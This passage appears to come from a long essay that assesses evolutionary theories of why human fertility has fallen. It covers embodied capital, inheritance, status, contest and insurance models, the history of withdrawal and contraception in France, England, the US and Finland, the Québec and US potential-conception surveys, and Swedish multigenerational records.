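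Researchers test Lack's theory by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If he was right, parents left with their original number of chicks should raise more survivors than parents who have had chicks added or taken away. Some experiments found this, but in others the enlarged broods, or even the reduced ones, produced the most survivors. One reason the prediction can fail is that many birds breed again in later years. Kestrel parents given extra chicks raised more young that season, but the parents were less likely to survive and their lifetime fitness was lower.

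People usually have children one at a time, and can decide after each birth whether to have another. Children of different ages compete for their parents' resources, but older ones can also help raise younger ones. Models that look for a single best clutch size therefore describe human families poorly, though much of the theory still treats parents as if they decided how many children to have all at once.

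The economist Gary Becker independently arrived at a similar trade-off. In his theory, parents value both the number and the quality of their children, so richer parents may spend more on each child rather than have more children. Economists can measure quality by schooling or income. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, for example, has a model in which family size and schooling maximize the children's total productivity. In an evolutionary theory, income matters only if it eventually leads to more descendants.

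### A test in grandchildren

The simplest test uses a multiplication:

grandchildren = number of children × average number of children that each of them has.

Suppose a couple has two children, each of whom has two children, which makes four grandchildren. With a third child, the couple would have fewer than four grandchildren only if the three children averaged fewer than 4/3 children each. If the first two still have two each, the couple has four grandchildren even if the third has none. A third child therefore reduces the number of grandchildren only if it lowers its siblings' combined number of children by more than the number it has itself.

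An extra child reduces a couple's total number of grandchildren only if the average number of grandchildren per child falls far enough, and the necessary fall is larger in smaller families. A sixth child must lower the average by more than a sixth, a third child by more than a third, and a second child by more than half. So if having one child maximizes a couple's grandchildren, that child must go on to have more than twice as many children as each of two siblings would have had on average. The trade-off between the number and quality of children cannot explain childlessness, because people without children have no grandchildren. A childless person could gain fitness only indirectly, by helping relatives to reproduce.

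The trade-off between having more children and giving each a better start is hard to measure by comparing families, because parents differ in how much they have to divide. Low gives the example of beetles. A female can lay more small eggs than large ones, but a very large female can lay many large eggs. Similarly, if rich parents have more children and also give each a better start, a simple comparison will hide the trade-off. Another bias can exaggerate it. Parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so a large number of births can look like the cause of child deaths when it is partly their result.

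Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of populations with high fertility and high mortality. More births often went with lower child survival, but only one study found that mothers with the most births had fewer surviving children than mothers with somewhat smaller families. Siblings competed less because children did useful work from an early age, relatives helped to raise them, and many deaths had causes that more parental care could not prevent. Among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, people with more siblings even tended to have more children themselves, perhaps because siblings shared food, childcare and access to land.

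Small families can therefore be adaptive only if something makes parental resources matter much more to children's reproduction than they did in most of these populations. The main models differ in what that factor is.

### Skills and embodied capital

In the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory, the decisive resource is embodied capital, meaning the skills, knowledge and health that investment, including education, builds up in a person. *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, by Kaplan and Lancaster, starts with how hunter-gatherers live. Hunting and extracting difficult foods take years to learn. Children eat more than they produce during those years, and adults later make up for it with a surplus. Kaplan and Lancaster propose that people evolved to adjust their investment in themselves and their children to what that investment would bring.

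Among foragers, a child who was well fed and had learned the local skills would gain little from further investment, so parents could do better by having another child. A woman's physical capacity for pregnancy also depended on her resources. Colleran describes the loss of this link as part of Kaplan's explanation of the demographic transition. A woman can accumulate money and qualifications without conceiving any sooner.

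In modern labour markets, investing more in a child continues to bring returns far beyond the point where it once stopped doing so. Kaplan and Lancaster report that in 1958, American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling, and that by 1990 they earned more than 3.5 times as much. Learning builds on earlier learning, so one year of good schooling makes the next more productive. Because employers choose among candidates, the amount of schooling a child needs also depends on how much other children have.

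Falling child mortality gives parents more reason to invest in a child's education, since the child is more likely to live long enough to use it. It also makes each birth more expensive. Suppose parents can pay to educate three children. If half of all children die in infancy, they can have six births and expect three survivors. If every child survives, they can afford only three births.

The returns differ between families, which may explain why wealthy people often reduced their fertility first. Their children were more likely to survive, and educated parents with access to good schools could turn time and money into children's skills more efficiently. At a predominantly black school in Cape Town, by contrast, pupils took 15 years on average to complete 12 grades, and only about 10% had passed the final examination by then. Parents there would get much less in return for having fewer children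 and keeping each in school longer. Kaplan and Lancaster argue that public health and public education later changed the incentives for poorer families, and fertility fell among them too.

Investing in one's own skills also delays births. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had an average of 2.77 children, compared with 2.22 for those with a high school diploma, 1.95 for those with a bachelor's degree and 1.43 for those with a graduate degree. Almost all the effect of education came from later marriage and a longer wait between marriage and the first birth.

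Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) use delayed childbearing to explain how fertility can fall below the number of children people want. Contraception prevents most births beyond the desired number, while women who start late may be unable to reach it. If all women want two children, but a fifth have only one and a tenth have none, the average is 1.6. Without effective contraception, unplanned births in other families would have offset the shortfall.

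Kaplan does not claim that any of this maximizes fitness today. He and Lancaster point out that children from large families in rich countries tend to get less education and earn less, but do not have fewer children of their own. They found no sign in their New Mexican data that having a small family leads to more grandchildren. If parents divided their budgets to leave the most descendants, people with higher incomes should also have more children than people with lower incomes, but they do not.

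Embodied capital theory is therefore a mismatch theory, and Lawson and Chen (2025) read it that way in *When parental care hurts*. In their summary, human reproductive psychology evolved when raising a child took fairly few resources, extra investment in children's skills brought modest returns, and many children died. Modern societies have reversed all three conditions, so a capacity to match care to its expected benefits now leads parents to have too few children to maximize their fitness.

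The weak point in Kaplan's theory is the claim that people had already evolved a psychological rule for having fewer, better-equipped children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find little evidence that people in high-fertility populations deliberately limited births to improve their children's prospects. Undernutrition, heavy work and prolonged breastfeeding reduced the chance of conception physiologically, without anyone weighing the drawbacks of another child. If the rule rarely affected family size before the demographic transition, it is hard to show that selection shaped it for that purpose. Kaplan can reply that people evolved to judge the benefits of investing in skills, and that physiology used to convert those judgments into births. In that case, contraception and money not only changed the conditions in which an old rule operated but also gave people conscious control over births,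 which their bodies had largely regulated.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder also suggest that people may limit births mainly to advance themselves rather than their children. This would also explain childlessness.

### When investment stops helping the child

Parents may also invest past the point where their children benefit. Lawson and Chen describe how parental care rose across 11 rich countries between 1965 and 2012, even as families got smaller. Among parents living with a child under 13, mothers' average time on childcare increased from 54 to 104 minutes a day, and fathers' from 16 to 59. The cost of raising a child to 17 in a middle-income American family rose much less. It reached $233,610 in 2015, 16% more than in the 1960s after adjusting for inflation.

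Lawson and Chen distinguish this general trend from "overparenting", which is controlling care that does not suit a child's stage of development and may do harm. Examples include settling a teenager's quarrels or contacting an adult child's employer. In Kaplan's theory, extra investment still makes children richer, although it leaves the parents with fewer descendants. Lawson and Chen propose that with overparenting, the benefit to the child also peaks and then declines. They argue that human childhood evolved to expose young people gradually to more challenge and failure, and that parents who prevent this interrupt normal development.

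Several reviews associate overparenting with anxiety, depression and lower confidence among young people, although the findings are mixed. Lawson and Chen suggest that it could lead young people to have fewer children themselves, by making it harder for them to form relationships or undermining their confidence as future parents. Few studies have examined this directly. The associations do not establish how much harm overparenting causes, because its definition is partly subjective and anxious children may prompt their parents to intervene more. There is some evidence that the harms are greater in the United States than in China, where close parental involvement fits better with social norms.

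Small families could still be a mismatch without this harm. Parents who give up a third child to pay for tuition could lose fitness even if the tuition greatly improves the lives of the first two.

### Inherited wealth

The anthropologist Ruth Mace has modelled fertility in societies where children need property from their parents to marry. Among East African herders, for example, a man's family usually has to provide livestock for his marriage.

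In an invented example, a family has 60 animals and a son needs 20 to marry. Three sons can each receive 20, but if the parents divide the herd equally among four, each gets 15 and none can marry, so the parents have no grandchildren through their sons. If a son needed 30 animals to marry, the best number of sons would fall to two. A fixed requirement like this can make the loss from one more child much steeper than it would be if resources were simply spread more thinly. Colleran reports that in Mace's early models, raising the costs of marriage and of bringing up children could in principle reduce the best number of children to a very low level.

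Field evidence supports the idea that heirs compete. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a study in rural Ethiopia, where the government had redistributed land to some families. Siblings had little effect on reproductive success in those families. Where people still inherited land from their parents, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children.

But parents do not have to divide property equally. In the herding example, they could give 20 animals to each of three sons and none to the fourth. He might be useful if a brother died, and having him would not stop the others from marrying. Many propertied families did something close to this. Kaplan and Lancaster describe Portuguese elites in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries who raised as many children as they could but endowed only some of them. Others became priests or nuns, or remained single, and could sometimes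 inherit if an older sibling of the same sex died.

Mace's model therefore predicts small families most strongly where parents feel obliged to treat their children equally and each child needs a large transfer of wealth. These conditions are common in modern societies, but inheritance now does less to determine who can have children. Colleran classes both Mace's model and Kaplan's as theories on which small families were once adaptive. Mace has since compared modern parenting to a runaway process, in which parents keep spending more to meet rising social standards even when the benefits become doubtful. Lawson and Chen note that Mace is more open-minded than Kaplan about the final effect on fitness.

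### High status as an investment in later descendants

Other theorists argue that small families can still maximize long-term fitness, which counts descendants over two or more generations. The anthropologists Alan Rogers and Henry Harpending proposed that parents in a stratified society might have fewer children to keep those children from falling into a lower class. Colleran explains that the advantage of having fewer children depends on how reproductive prospects differ between people who move up and people who move down, and particularly on reproductive failure in the lowest class.

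Suppose an upper-class child eventually produces three descendants and a lower-class child produces one. In a family of two, each child has a 90% chance of staying in the upper class. In a family of four, the same wealth must go further and the chance falls to 30%. The expected numbers of later descendants are

two children: 2 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) = 5.6

four children: 4 × (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 6.4.

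The larger family still leaves more descendants, despite the much greater risk of losing status. If a lower-class child produces only 0.2 descendants on average, the family of two leaves 5.4 and the family of four leaves 4.2. With these chances of keeping status, a small family is the better strategy only if lower-class children have less than about a quarter of the reproductive success of upper-class ones.

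That could happen in a society where poor people often failed to marry or lost most of their children. It is much less plausible in rich countries today, where nearly all children survive and people with low incomes can have families. Higher income still helps men marry in some places, such as Japan and South Korea, but the model works only if this advantage is large enough to outweigh the extra children in larger families.

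James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed that the advantage of status comes from surviving rare disasters. In ordinary times, a family that puts resources into status may have fewer descendants than its neighbours. In a famine or other crisis, however, high-status people have first claim on scarce food and are more likely to survive. Their descendants could then make up a larger share of the population than those of families that grew faster in good times.

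A high-status lineage that only replaces itself in ordinary generations can do better over time than one that multiplies by 1.2, if status protects it in a crisis. If a crisis comes once in ten generations, or about 250 years, and kills 90% of the faster-growing lineage but 30% of the high-status one, the first ends the period at 52% of its original size and the second at 70%. If 20% of the faster-growing lineage survive instead of 10%, it ends at 103% and does better than the high-status lineage.

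The difference between three surviving children and two is larger, a factor of 1.5 in each generation. Over nine ordinary generations, the larger families would leave 38 times as many descendants. If 70% of the high-status lineage then survive the crisis, it will be the more numerous only if fewer than 2% of the other lineage survive. So Boone and Kessler's mechanism can favour somewhat smaller families, but it could favour differences in fertility as large as modern ones only if crises were very severe or frequent and high-status families were unusually well protected from them. Orlov, in later modelling that cites their work, found a similar dependence on severity. When mortality was low, the best strategy depended on wage differences, but when it was severe, putting status first was best whatever the wages.

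### Escalating contests for resources

Hill and Reeve proposed a model in which families compete for resources in escalating contests. A child's prospects depend on having more than rivals have, so when one family invests more in each child, others must do the same to keep up. If everyone's resources double, nobody gains an advantage, which could help explain why fertility does not rise with wealth.

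A simplified contest shows what would make small families win. Let parents divide resources *R* equally among *n* children, and let each child's share of the next generation be proportional to its resources raised to the power *a*. The family's total share is then proportional to

*n* × (*R*/*n*)^*a* = *R*^*a* × *n*^(1 − *a*).

Having more children increases the family's share if *a* is less than 1, and having fewer does if *a* is more than 1. At *a* = 0.5, a child with twice the resources has only 1.41 times the reproductive success, so two such children have less total success than four with half the resources each. At *a* = 1.5, the figure is 2.83 times, and the two have more total success than the four. For *a* to exceed 1, early advantages would have to help people gain further advantages, as when a good degree leads to a job that leads to more wealth. The formula implies that one child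 is best whenever *a* stays above 1, so for two to be best, the extra gain must level off at some point.

The anthropologist Paul Hooper and colleagues modeled a similar contest mathematically. According to The Fiscal Times, Hooper argued that fertility has fallen most where people compete intensely for jobs and can display status through an enormous variety of consumer goods. He suggested that inequality strengthens this competition. The model showed that the idea was biologically plausible, but not that it explains actual birth rates.

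Escalating competition for jobs makes small families adaptive only if extra resources bring more than proportional gains in reproduction. A contest can double the winner's salary without doubling the number of grandchildren. In that case, small families are economically sensible but not adaptive, though this could still be a mismatch of the kind that Yong and colleagues propose.

### Births as insurance

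Small families might also be adaptive because parents no longer need extra births to offset child deaths. According to this argument, people have some children to replace those who die and others as insurance against deaths they expect. Both reasons weaken when child mortality falls.

The effect can be large. Suppose parents want at least a 95% chance that two children will reach the age of 15, and that deaths are independent. At the 1880s survival rate of 73% in the Finnish parish records, they need five births, which give a 97.9% chance, because four give only 93.7%. At the 1970s rate of 99%, two births are enough, with a 98% chance. The rule produces a fall from five births to two, about the same as the fall in births per mother in the records.

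The insurance argument explains why parents who want two surviving children need fewer births when child mortality falls, but it doesn't show that two births maximize fitness. Five births at 73% survival produce an average of 3.65 survivors, while two births at 99% produce 1.98. After mortality falls, parents who have only enough births to be fairly sure of two survivors will have fewer descendants on average than if they had more births, unless a larger surviving family would harm the children's own reproduction. The argument also doesn't explain why selection would have made people want two surviving children, or why fertility falls far below two.

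Another theory concerns variation between good and bad times. If having too many children in a bad period risks losing all of them, while having too few risks leaving no survivors, parents may do best by adjusting their births to the uncertainty they face. Lower and more predictable mortality would then favour fewer births. Colleran lists this among the hypotheses on which low fertility is adaptive.

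Lower mortality may also strengthen the quantity–quality trade-off. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe an analysis of African national surveys in which family size made a larger relative difference to child survival where overall mortality was low. When disease kills many children regardless of what parents do, concentrating resources on a few is risky. Once those deaths become rare, differences in parental care matter more to which children survive.

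### Which models apply to fitness today

The models make different predictions, and only some imply that parents with small families are maximizing their fitness now. The last column follows Colleran's classification, except where it gives Mace's own view.

| Model | What should happen if it is right | Does low fertility maximize fitness today? |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan: embodied capital | Births fall as education brings higher pay, and richer parents spend more on each child | No, but the decision rule once did |
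| Mace: inherited wealth | Births fall as it becomes more expensive to set up a child for marriage | Perhaps not, though the strategy once did; Mace leaves the question more open |
| Rogers and Harpending: social mobility | Children from small families keep their status, and their status brings more descendants | Yes |
| Boone and Kessler: rare crises | High-status lineages lose ground in ordinary times and regain it in disasters | Yes, over many generations |
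| Hill and Reeve: escalating contests | Births fall when small advantages in resources lead to much greater reproductive success | Yes |
| Insurance and variation in survival | Births fall as child survival becomes higher and more predictable | Yes |

If small families improve long-term fitness, their descendants must eventually catch up in number with those of larger families. Colleran writes that nobody has found evidence of this. She also asks how many generations researchers should count, and why selection would favour a strategy that brings a benefit only after several generations. If theorists can always place the benefit one generation later, no finite set of family records can refute them. Boone and Kessler's idea avoids this problem only if researchers state how often crises must occur and how much status must protect families during them.

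Theoretical work also suggests that lineages with small families cannot easily make up for their lower fertility in later generations. Colleran reports that Low and colleagues modelled competition between lineages that had many children early and lineages that had few children late. They found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which the late, low-fertility lineages persisted at the expense of the others. Such conditions may have existed in some highly unequal societies with repeated disasters, but they are unlikely to explain low fertility in countries as different as Thailand and Japan. Lawson and Chen think multigenerational records from rich populations, including Sweden, contradict the adaptive models.

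Behavioural ecologists have also become more doubtful about how much the quantity–quality trade-off explains. Lawson and Mace (2011), in *Parental investment and the optimization of human family size*, reviewed evidence for optimization in traditional and industrialized populations. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) concluded that the trade-off played only a modest role before the demographic transition, and that modern parents do not trade quantity for quality in a way that maximizes fitness.

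In *When not to have another baby* (2014), Mace nevertheless argues that researchers can use the methods of behavioural ecology to generate and test hypotheses about why people have few or no children, as well as why they have many. She discusses child maltreatment, homosexual preference, menopause and small families after the demographic transition, all of which seem to challenge evolutionary theory. Her argument defends a research method and does not require every small family to maximize fitness.

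Low's account of Thailand shows how the method can be useful without that assumption. Fertility there fell rapidly before the country had industrialized. Secondary education cost money but gave access to stable jobs, and parents discussed how many children they could afford to send to school. A behavioural ecologist can predict that couples facing higher school costs or better returns from education will have fewer children than otherwise similar couples. Finding this would support the idea that people respond flexibly to costs and benefits, but it would not show that they gained descendants by doing so, because they would respond the same way if they were following Kaplan's once-adaptive rule.

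## What the history of birth control and sexual behaviour shows

If new contraceptive devices caused the fall in births, it should have started only after they arrived. Historical records show that it started well before then in France and the United States. In England, it started about two decades after rubber condoms went on sale, but couples' methods were changing little at the time.

### When births began to fall

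*The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) used online family trees covering millions of people to date the start of France's fertility decline to about 1760, more than a century before the rest of Europe. The average number of children per woman fell from more than 4.5 to 3.5 in under 40 years, while English women were still having about six, according to Works in Progress' *France's baby bust* (2023), a popular account of the same research. Family trees often leave out brothers and sisters, so Blanc selected trees that recorded siblings and checked the results against parish and census figures. *The fall of marital fertility in nineteenth-century France* dates the fall in births within marriage to after 1800, with the rate down by a third in 1840 and by half in 1900. On either dating, French births had fallen substantially before rubber condoms were sold.

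When fertility began to fall in France, about half of children still died before the age of five, so the decline came too early to be explained by parents needing fewer births once more children survived. Blanc attributes it to the weakening of the Catholic Church. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to swear loyalty to the state, and he treats refusals as a sign that the Church remained strong locally. Fertility began to fall later where more priests refused. Before 1760, fertility had been no higher in these places than elsewhere, and the children of migrants had family sizes that reflected the district their parents came from. Blanc suggests that the Church's decline let couples have the smaller families they already wanted.

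The birth rate in England and Wales turned sharply downwards in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, found that birth rates among people of British origin abroad turned downwards at the same time. Births in Ontario and Nova Scotia, which were mainly British, matched or exceeded those in mainly French Quebec until 1876, then fell well below them. British families in the United States and South Africa also diverged from neighbours under the same laws and economic conditions.

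Beach and Hanlon connect this to the 1877 trial of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, two secularists who had published a book defending the right to choose one's family size. Births fell more in places that had gained a newspaper just before the trial than in places that gained one after coverage of it had died down. The book included basic advice on contraception, so the trial may have spread knowledge of contraception as well as making it more respectable, though it did not introduce a new device.

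Goldin reports that white women in the United States had an average of seven children in 1810, four in 1880 and two in 1933. Better survival offset part of this fall. Around 1870, an average of 3.41 of a woman's 4.55 children lived to age five, compared with about 2.03 out of 2.12 in 1935. Between those dates, births per woman fell by 53% and surviving children per woman by 40%.

Manufacturers began selling rubber condoms in the 1850s. The table compares the dates of rubber condoms, the pill and legal abortion with those of the three declines.

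| | France | England | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting decline begins | About 1760 | 1877 | Early nineteenth century |
| Births around the arrival of rubber condoms | A third below the 1800 level within marriage by 1840 | More than six per woman among those who married in the 1860s | 4.55 per white woman around 1870 |
| Births before the pill | Half the 1800 level within marriage by 1900 | Fewer than three per woman among those who married in the 1910s | 2 per white woman in 1933; 3.74 per woman in 1957 |
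| Contraceptive pill becomes legally available | 1967 | 1961 | 1960 |
| Abortion becomes legal | 1975 | 1968 | 1973 (nationwide) |
| Total fertility rate in 1980 | Below 2.1 | Below 2.1 (whole UK) | Below 2.1 |

The American total fertility rate fell by 5 births per woman between 1810 and 1933. It is now 1.57, so more than nine tenths of the net fall since 1810 happened before the pill. The comparison is rough because the early figures cover only white women and 1933 was during the Great Depression. Rubber condoms could have contributed to the later part of the fall before 1933, but not to its beginning.

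The American baby boom is further evidence that birth control methods alone do not determine how many children people have. Fertility nearly doubled between 1933 and 1957, although couples had not lost any means of preventing births. Goldin attributes the first part of the rise to economic recovery, exemptions from military service for married men and fathers, and the return of the troops.

### How couples limited births without modern methods

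Most relied on withdrawal, in which the man pulls out before ejaculating. People had known about it since ancient times. Condoms in eighteenth-century France, made of linen or animal gut, were expensive and uncommon. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man" had reached the countryside, which Blanc takes as a reference to withdrawal.

Withdrawal often fails, but it can still greatly reduce the size of a family. Suppose again that a couple has a 20% chance of conceiving each month, and that each pregnancy and the infertile period after it together take 15 months. In 15 years they would have about nine children. If withdrawal prevents 90% of conceptions, the monthly chance drops to 2%, the average wait for a conception rises from 5 months to 50, and they would have about three.

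English couples went on using withdrawal long after alternatives were on sale. Szreter and Fisher (2001) interviewed 74 people in working-class Blackburn and suburban Hertfordshire for *Courtship, birth control and sexuality in two contrasting communities in England 1930-1950*. Those who married between the wars usually had one or two children. They used withdrawal and condoms far more than caps, pessaries or abortion, and many women preferred to leave contraception to their husbands. *Going up to Heaven*, the London Review of Books' review of Fisher's book on birth control between 1918 and 1960, describes withdrawal as a conscious choice rather than a last resort. Among British couples who married between 1930 and 1960 and used birth control, nearly half used withdrawal at some time.

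Abstinence played some part, but it is hard to say how much. Szreter and Fisher investigated whether married couples had lived in a "culture of abstinence". Many of their interviewees disapproved of sexual indulgence but had very different ideas of what restraint required. One woman said that people who did not want a family "should learn to behave themselves", and added that she and her husband had sex once or twice a week, using withdrawal.

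Late marriage had limited births in western Europe for centuries, since most births were within marriage and many women did not marry until their mid-twenties. But it does not explain the decline in the Finnish parishes that Liu and colleagues studied. Mothers there were 26.6 on average at their first birth in the 1880s and 25.6 in the 1970s, and the interval between births stayed at a little over two years. Births declined because couples stopped having children earlier, with the mother's age at her last birth falling from 38 to 30.

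Most of the Finnish decline also came before the pill. Births per mother fell from 5.3 to 2.1, and 84% of that fall had already happened among mothers who had their first child in the 1940s. These mothers had 2.6 children on average and usually finished having children within about five years.

Past abortion rates are difficult to measure because abortion was usually illegal. Goldin thinks it was unimportant in the nineteenth-century decline in American fertility. Where abortion later became a common method of birth control, banning it could raise births abruptly, as in Romania in 1967, but Goldin notes that such spikes rarely lasted.

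The familiar account of mismatch, which writers on AI also use, depends on an invention that separated sex from pregnancy and to which evolved desires were not adapted. Withdrawal also separates the two, but it required no invention, and a man had to interrupt sex every time to avoid a child. Couples taking the pill can follow their sexual desires with little thought of births, whereas couples using withdrawal or abstinence must repeatedly put a wish to avoid births ahead of those desires. The history therefore suggests that this wish was already strong before modern contraceptives, and the wish is what needs an evolutionary explanation.

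### Births among foragers

Limits on births are much older than any of these declines. Potts and Campbell, in *History of Contraception*, put the total fertility rate in prehistoric societies at about four to six, and estimate that roughly half of the children died before they could reproduce. On those figures, the average woman who lived through her fertile years had two or three children who reached adulthood. Girls did not mature until their late teens, and frequent breastfeeding delayed the next conception. Among the !Kung, mothers nursed for several years and gave birth about every four years.

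Ethnographers have also described infanticide in some foraging societies, typically when a baby was deformed, was one of twins, or was born while an older sibling still needed carrying and nursing. No one knows how common it was in prehistory.

The claim that sex used to lead to babies needs qualifying for foragers, because a nursing mother could have regular sex for two or three years without conceiving. Desire was linked to births over a lifetime, but only weakly from month to month. Infanticide, unlike this spacing, required a decision, which suggests that attachment to infants did not guarantee care for every child. Neither practice shows that foragers wanted small families. Wide spacing can increase the number of children who survive, particularly when a mother has to carry the youngest while she gathers food.

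### Status and potential conceptions in Québec

The contraception chain also predicts which men have the most children. In many traditional societies, high-ranking men had more wives and more children, while in rich countries rank and fertility are often unrelated. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse asked whether high-ranking men still had more of the sex that would once have led to children.

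He estimated each man's potential conceptions, meaning the number of pregnancies he would have caused without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula as a sum with one term for each partner:

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*P*₁] + [1 − (1 − *p*)^*P*₂] + …

Here *p* is the chance that one act of intercourse leads to conception, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the numbers of acts with each partner in a given period. No partner can add more than one conception in that period, so extra partners add more potential conceptions than extra sex with the same partner. If *p* is 3%, 100 acts with one woman give 0.95 potential conceptions, while 25 acts with each of four women give 2.13.

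Pérusse surveyed 433 people in Québec. After adjustment for age, men's social status correlated at 0.00 with their number of children and at 0.16 with their potential conceptions. The latter correlation rose to 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse concluded that men had evolved to want sex and partners rather than children as such, and that women still preferred men with status, who therefore still had more sex. Without contraception and monogamy, he argued, these men would also have had more children.

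Pérusse's evidence is weaker than his abstract suggests. There he describes the sample as representative and reports that status explains up to 62% of the variation in potential fertility. But a correlation of 0.16 accounts for under 3% of the variation, and one of 0.63 for only about 40%, so the 62% figure cannot apply to men in general. Kanazawa, who accepts the conclusion, lists critics' objections to the method. The participants were white French speakers whom Pérusse found through the acquaintances of students at two universities, some subgroups had as few as eight members, and simple correlations could reflect other differences between the men.

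Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults, using data from 1988 to 1996. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more partners since the age of 18 and more frequent sex in the past year, after adjustment for age, race, marital status and religion. Income was unrelated to the number of partners unmarried women reported. This is much better evidence that the pattern exists, but it is weak. Among unmarried men, an increase of one standard deviation in income was associated with an increase of only 0.09 standard deviations in partners over five years.

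Both studies also rely on men's own reports. In surveys, men usually report more female partners than women report male partners. The averages should match in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, so some people must be misreporting. If higher-status men exaggerate more, they will appear to have more potential conceptions even when their behaviour is the same. Errors in the number of partners matter especially because each additional partner adds a term to the formula.

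The lack of a link between men's income and births may also be partly an artefact. Kanazawa reports a correlation of −0.02 between men's income and their number of children, after adjusting for whether they are married. But he also found that richer men are more likely to marry, so the adjustment removes one of the main ways in which income could lead to children.

Pérusse's survey cannot separate the effect of contraception from that of monogamy. French Canadians were monogamous when they had very large families, so monogamy might have weakened the link between status and births long before contraceptives could have. Separating the two effects would require comparable records from before and after contraception became common. Even if contraception did remove the link, this would explain why high-status men no longer have more children than other men. It would not explain why the average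 man has so few, because status and births can be unrelated whether a population averages six children or one.

### Less sex and fewer couples

If people desire sex as much as before and only its consequences have changed, they should have at least as much of it, because they have less reason to fear pregnancy. Yet in the 2024 General Social Survey, about a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 29 reported no sex in the past year, roughly twice the share in 2010.

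People are also forming fewer couples. Hanania, in *Why We've Been Thinking about the Fertility Crisis Wrong* (2026), calls low fertility partly a "coupling crisis" and notes that births among married Americans have held up relatively well. He warns that this may be a statistical artefact, for instance if people who don't want children have become less likely to marry, so that those who do marry are more committed to having a family.

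The American birth rate fell from 69 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2007, when it was unusually high, to 55 in 2023. Goldin reports that a drop in teenage births accounts for 37% of the fall up to 2019. That drop could reflect less sex, better contraception or both. Childlessness has risen sharply among women who have recently reached 40, including those without a college education, though not to an unprecedented level. Among college graduates, the share of women who never had a child fell from 28% of those born in 1955 to 17.5% of those born in 1974, before rising again.

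The argument that contraception broke the link between sex and births does not by itself predict less sex or fewer couples. A defender can answer that a strong desire for sex does not guarantee a partner, and that people may now satisfy the desire in other ways. Pornography would then be the human equivalent of the jewel beetle's beer bottle. This is a reasonable extension of the mismatch view, but it replaces the original mechanism, in which contraceptives keep sex from leading to births, with one in which a substitute prevents the sex. The extension predicts that partnered sex should fall most among the heaviest users of substitutes, and that the substitutes cause the fall rather than just occupying people who are already alone.

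Hanania suggests that phones and home entertainment are a substitute for company rather than for sex. In his view, our ancestors were so rarely alone that people evolved to take solitude whenever they could get it, much as they evolved to eat rich food when it was available. These technologies now let people be alone as much as they want. One reader of his essay replied that phones instead provide constant, easy company, which spares people the anxiety of approaching strangers.

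Both ideas are speculative. Hanania offers little direct evidence for an evolved preference for solitude beyond the behaviour he wants to explain. Researchers would need to show that people choose to be alone even when they have no device to entertain them. Neither idea can explain the older declines, because English couples in 1877 and American couples in the 1960s had no smartphones. At most, substitutes might explain why fertility has dropped further since about 2010.

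### How much modern contraceptives can explain

The pill did contribute to the fall in fertility after the baby boom. Goldin cites research by Bailey that used changes in American states' differing laws on selling contraceptives to show that the pill was important in the initial decline. Once unmarried women gained access to the pill in the late 1960s and early 1970s, they could postpone marriage without giving up sex, and many used the time to train for a profession. College graduates born in 1961 married almost three years later than those born in 1948. Goldin thinks that these indirect effects reduced births more than the direct effect of contraception.

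Contraceptives can lower fertility in two ways. They prevent unwanted births, and they make it easier to delay wanted ones. Suppose women want two children on average, but have another 0.5 unintentionally because their contraceptives are unreliable. A perfect contraceptive would reduce the average from 2.5 to 2. It could reduce it below 2 only if some women postponed for too long or changed their minds while they waited. Goldin suspects that some of the first women to enter male-dominated professions put off having children until it was biologically too late.

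Neither route explains why people came to want two children rather than five. Modern contraceptives cannot account for the start of the French, English or American decline, and in the American and Finnish records most of the fall was over before the pill appeared. Modern contraceptives probably contributed most by reducing unplanned births after 1960, helping people start families later, and keeping fertility from rising again by accident. Goldin writes that providing contraception and legal abortion is "never sufficient and not always necessary" to lower births, and cites evidence that modern methods had a limited effect in Burkina Faso. If evolutionary mismatch explains the wish for a small family, the cause must be something other than contraceptives, such as competition for status or long education.

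## Family records across several generations

Records that link several generations let researchers test whether the descendants of small families ever catch up in number with those of large ones. In the most complete of these records, which are Swedish, people with more children had more descendants in every generation that researchers could follow.

### Four generations in Sweden

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) is a study of people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The researchers traced 98% of the 14,192 live births and excluded people who emigrated permanently before age 60, which left 13,672. The sample resembled Sweden as a whole in infant mortality and fertility, though more of its members came from towns. The researchers used national registers to find nearly all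 of the sample's descendants born by the end of 2009.

Family size fell sharply over the period. The sample members' parents had an average of 3.2 children, a figure that excludes childless couples. The sample members had 1.7, including those who had none, and their children had 1.8. The sample members' grandchildren had 0.7 by 2009, but many were still young.

The researchers measured social success by school marks, entry to university and family income. They measured reproductive success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. According to the adaptive theories, a small family should improve social success and, through it, reproductive success.

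Growing up in a smaller family did improve education and income. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and family incomes 0.21 higher. The difference for university entry was 0.96 on a comparable scale. These figures take account of the parents' social position, the mother's age and several characteristics of the birth. The parents' social position mattered more than family size. Having parents in the higher non-manual occupations rather than unskilled manual work was associated with an advantage of 0.41 in marks, 0.77 in income and 1.41 in university entry.

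A small family also helped children most when their parents were already well off. One explanation Goodman and her colleagues discuss is that the welfare state pays for basic schooling however many siblings a child has, while parents pay for private tuition and other extras. Only richer families can afford much of these extras, so only their children lose much by sharing them with more siblings.

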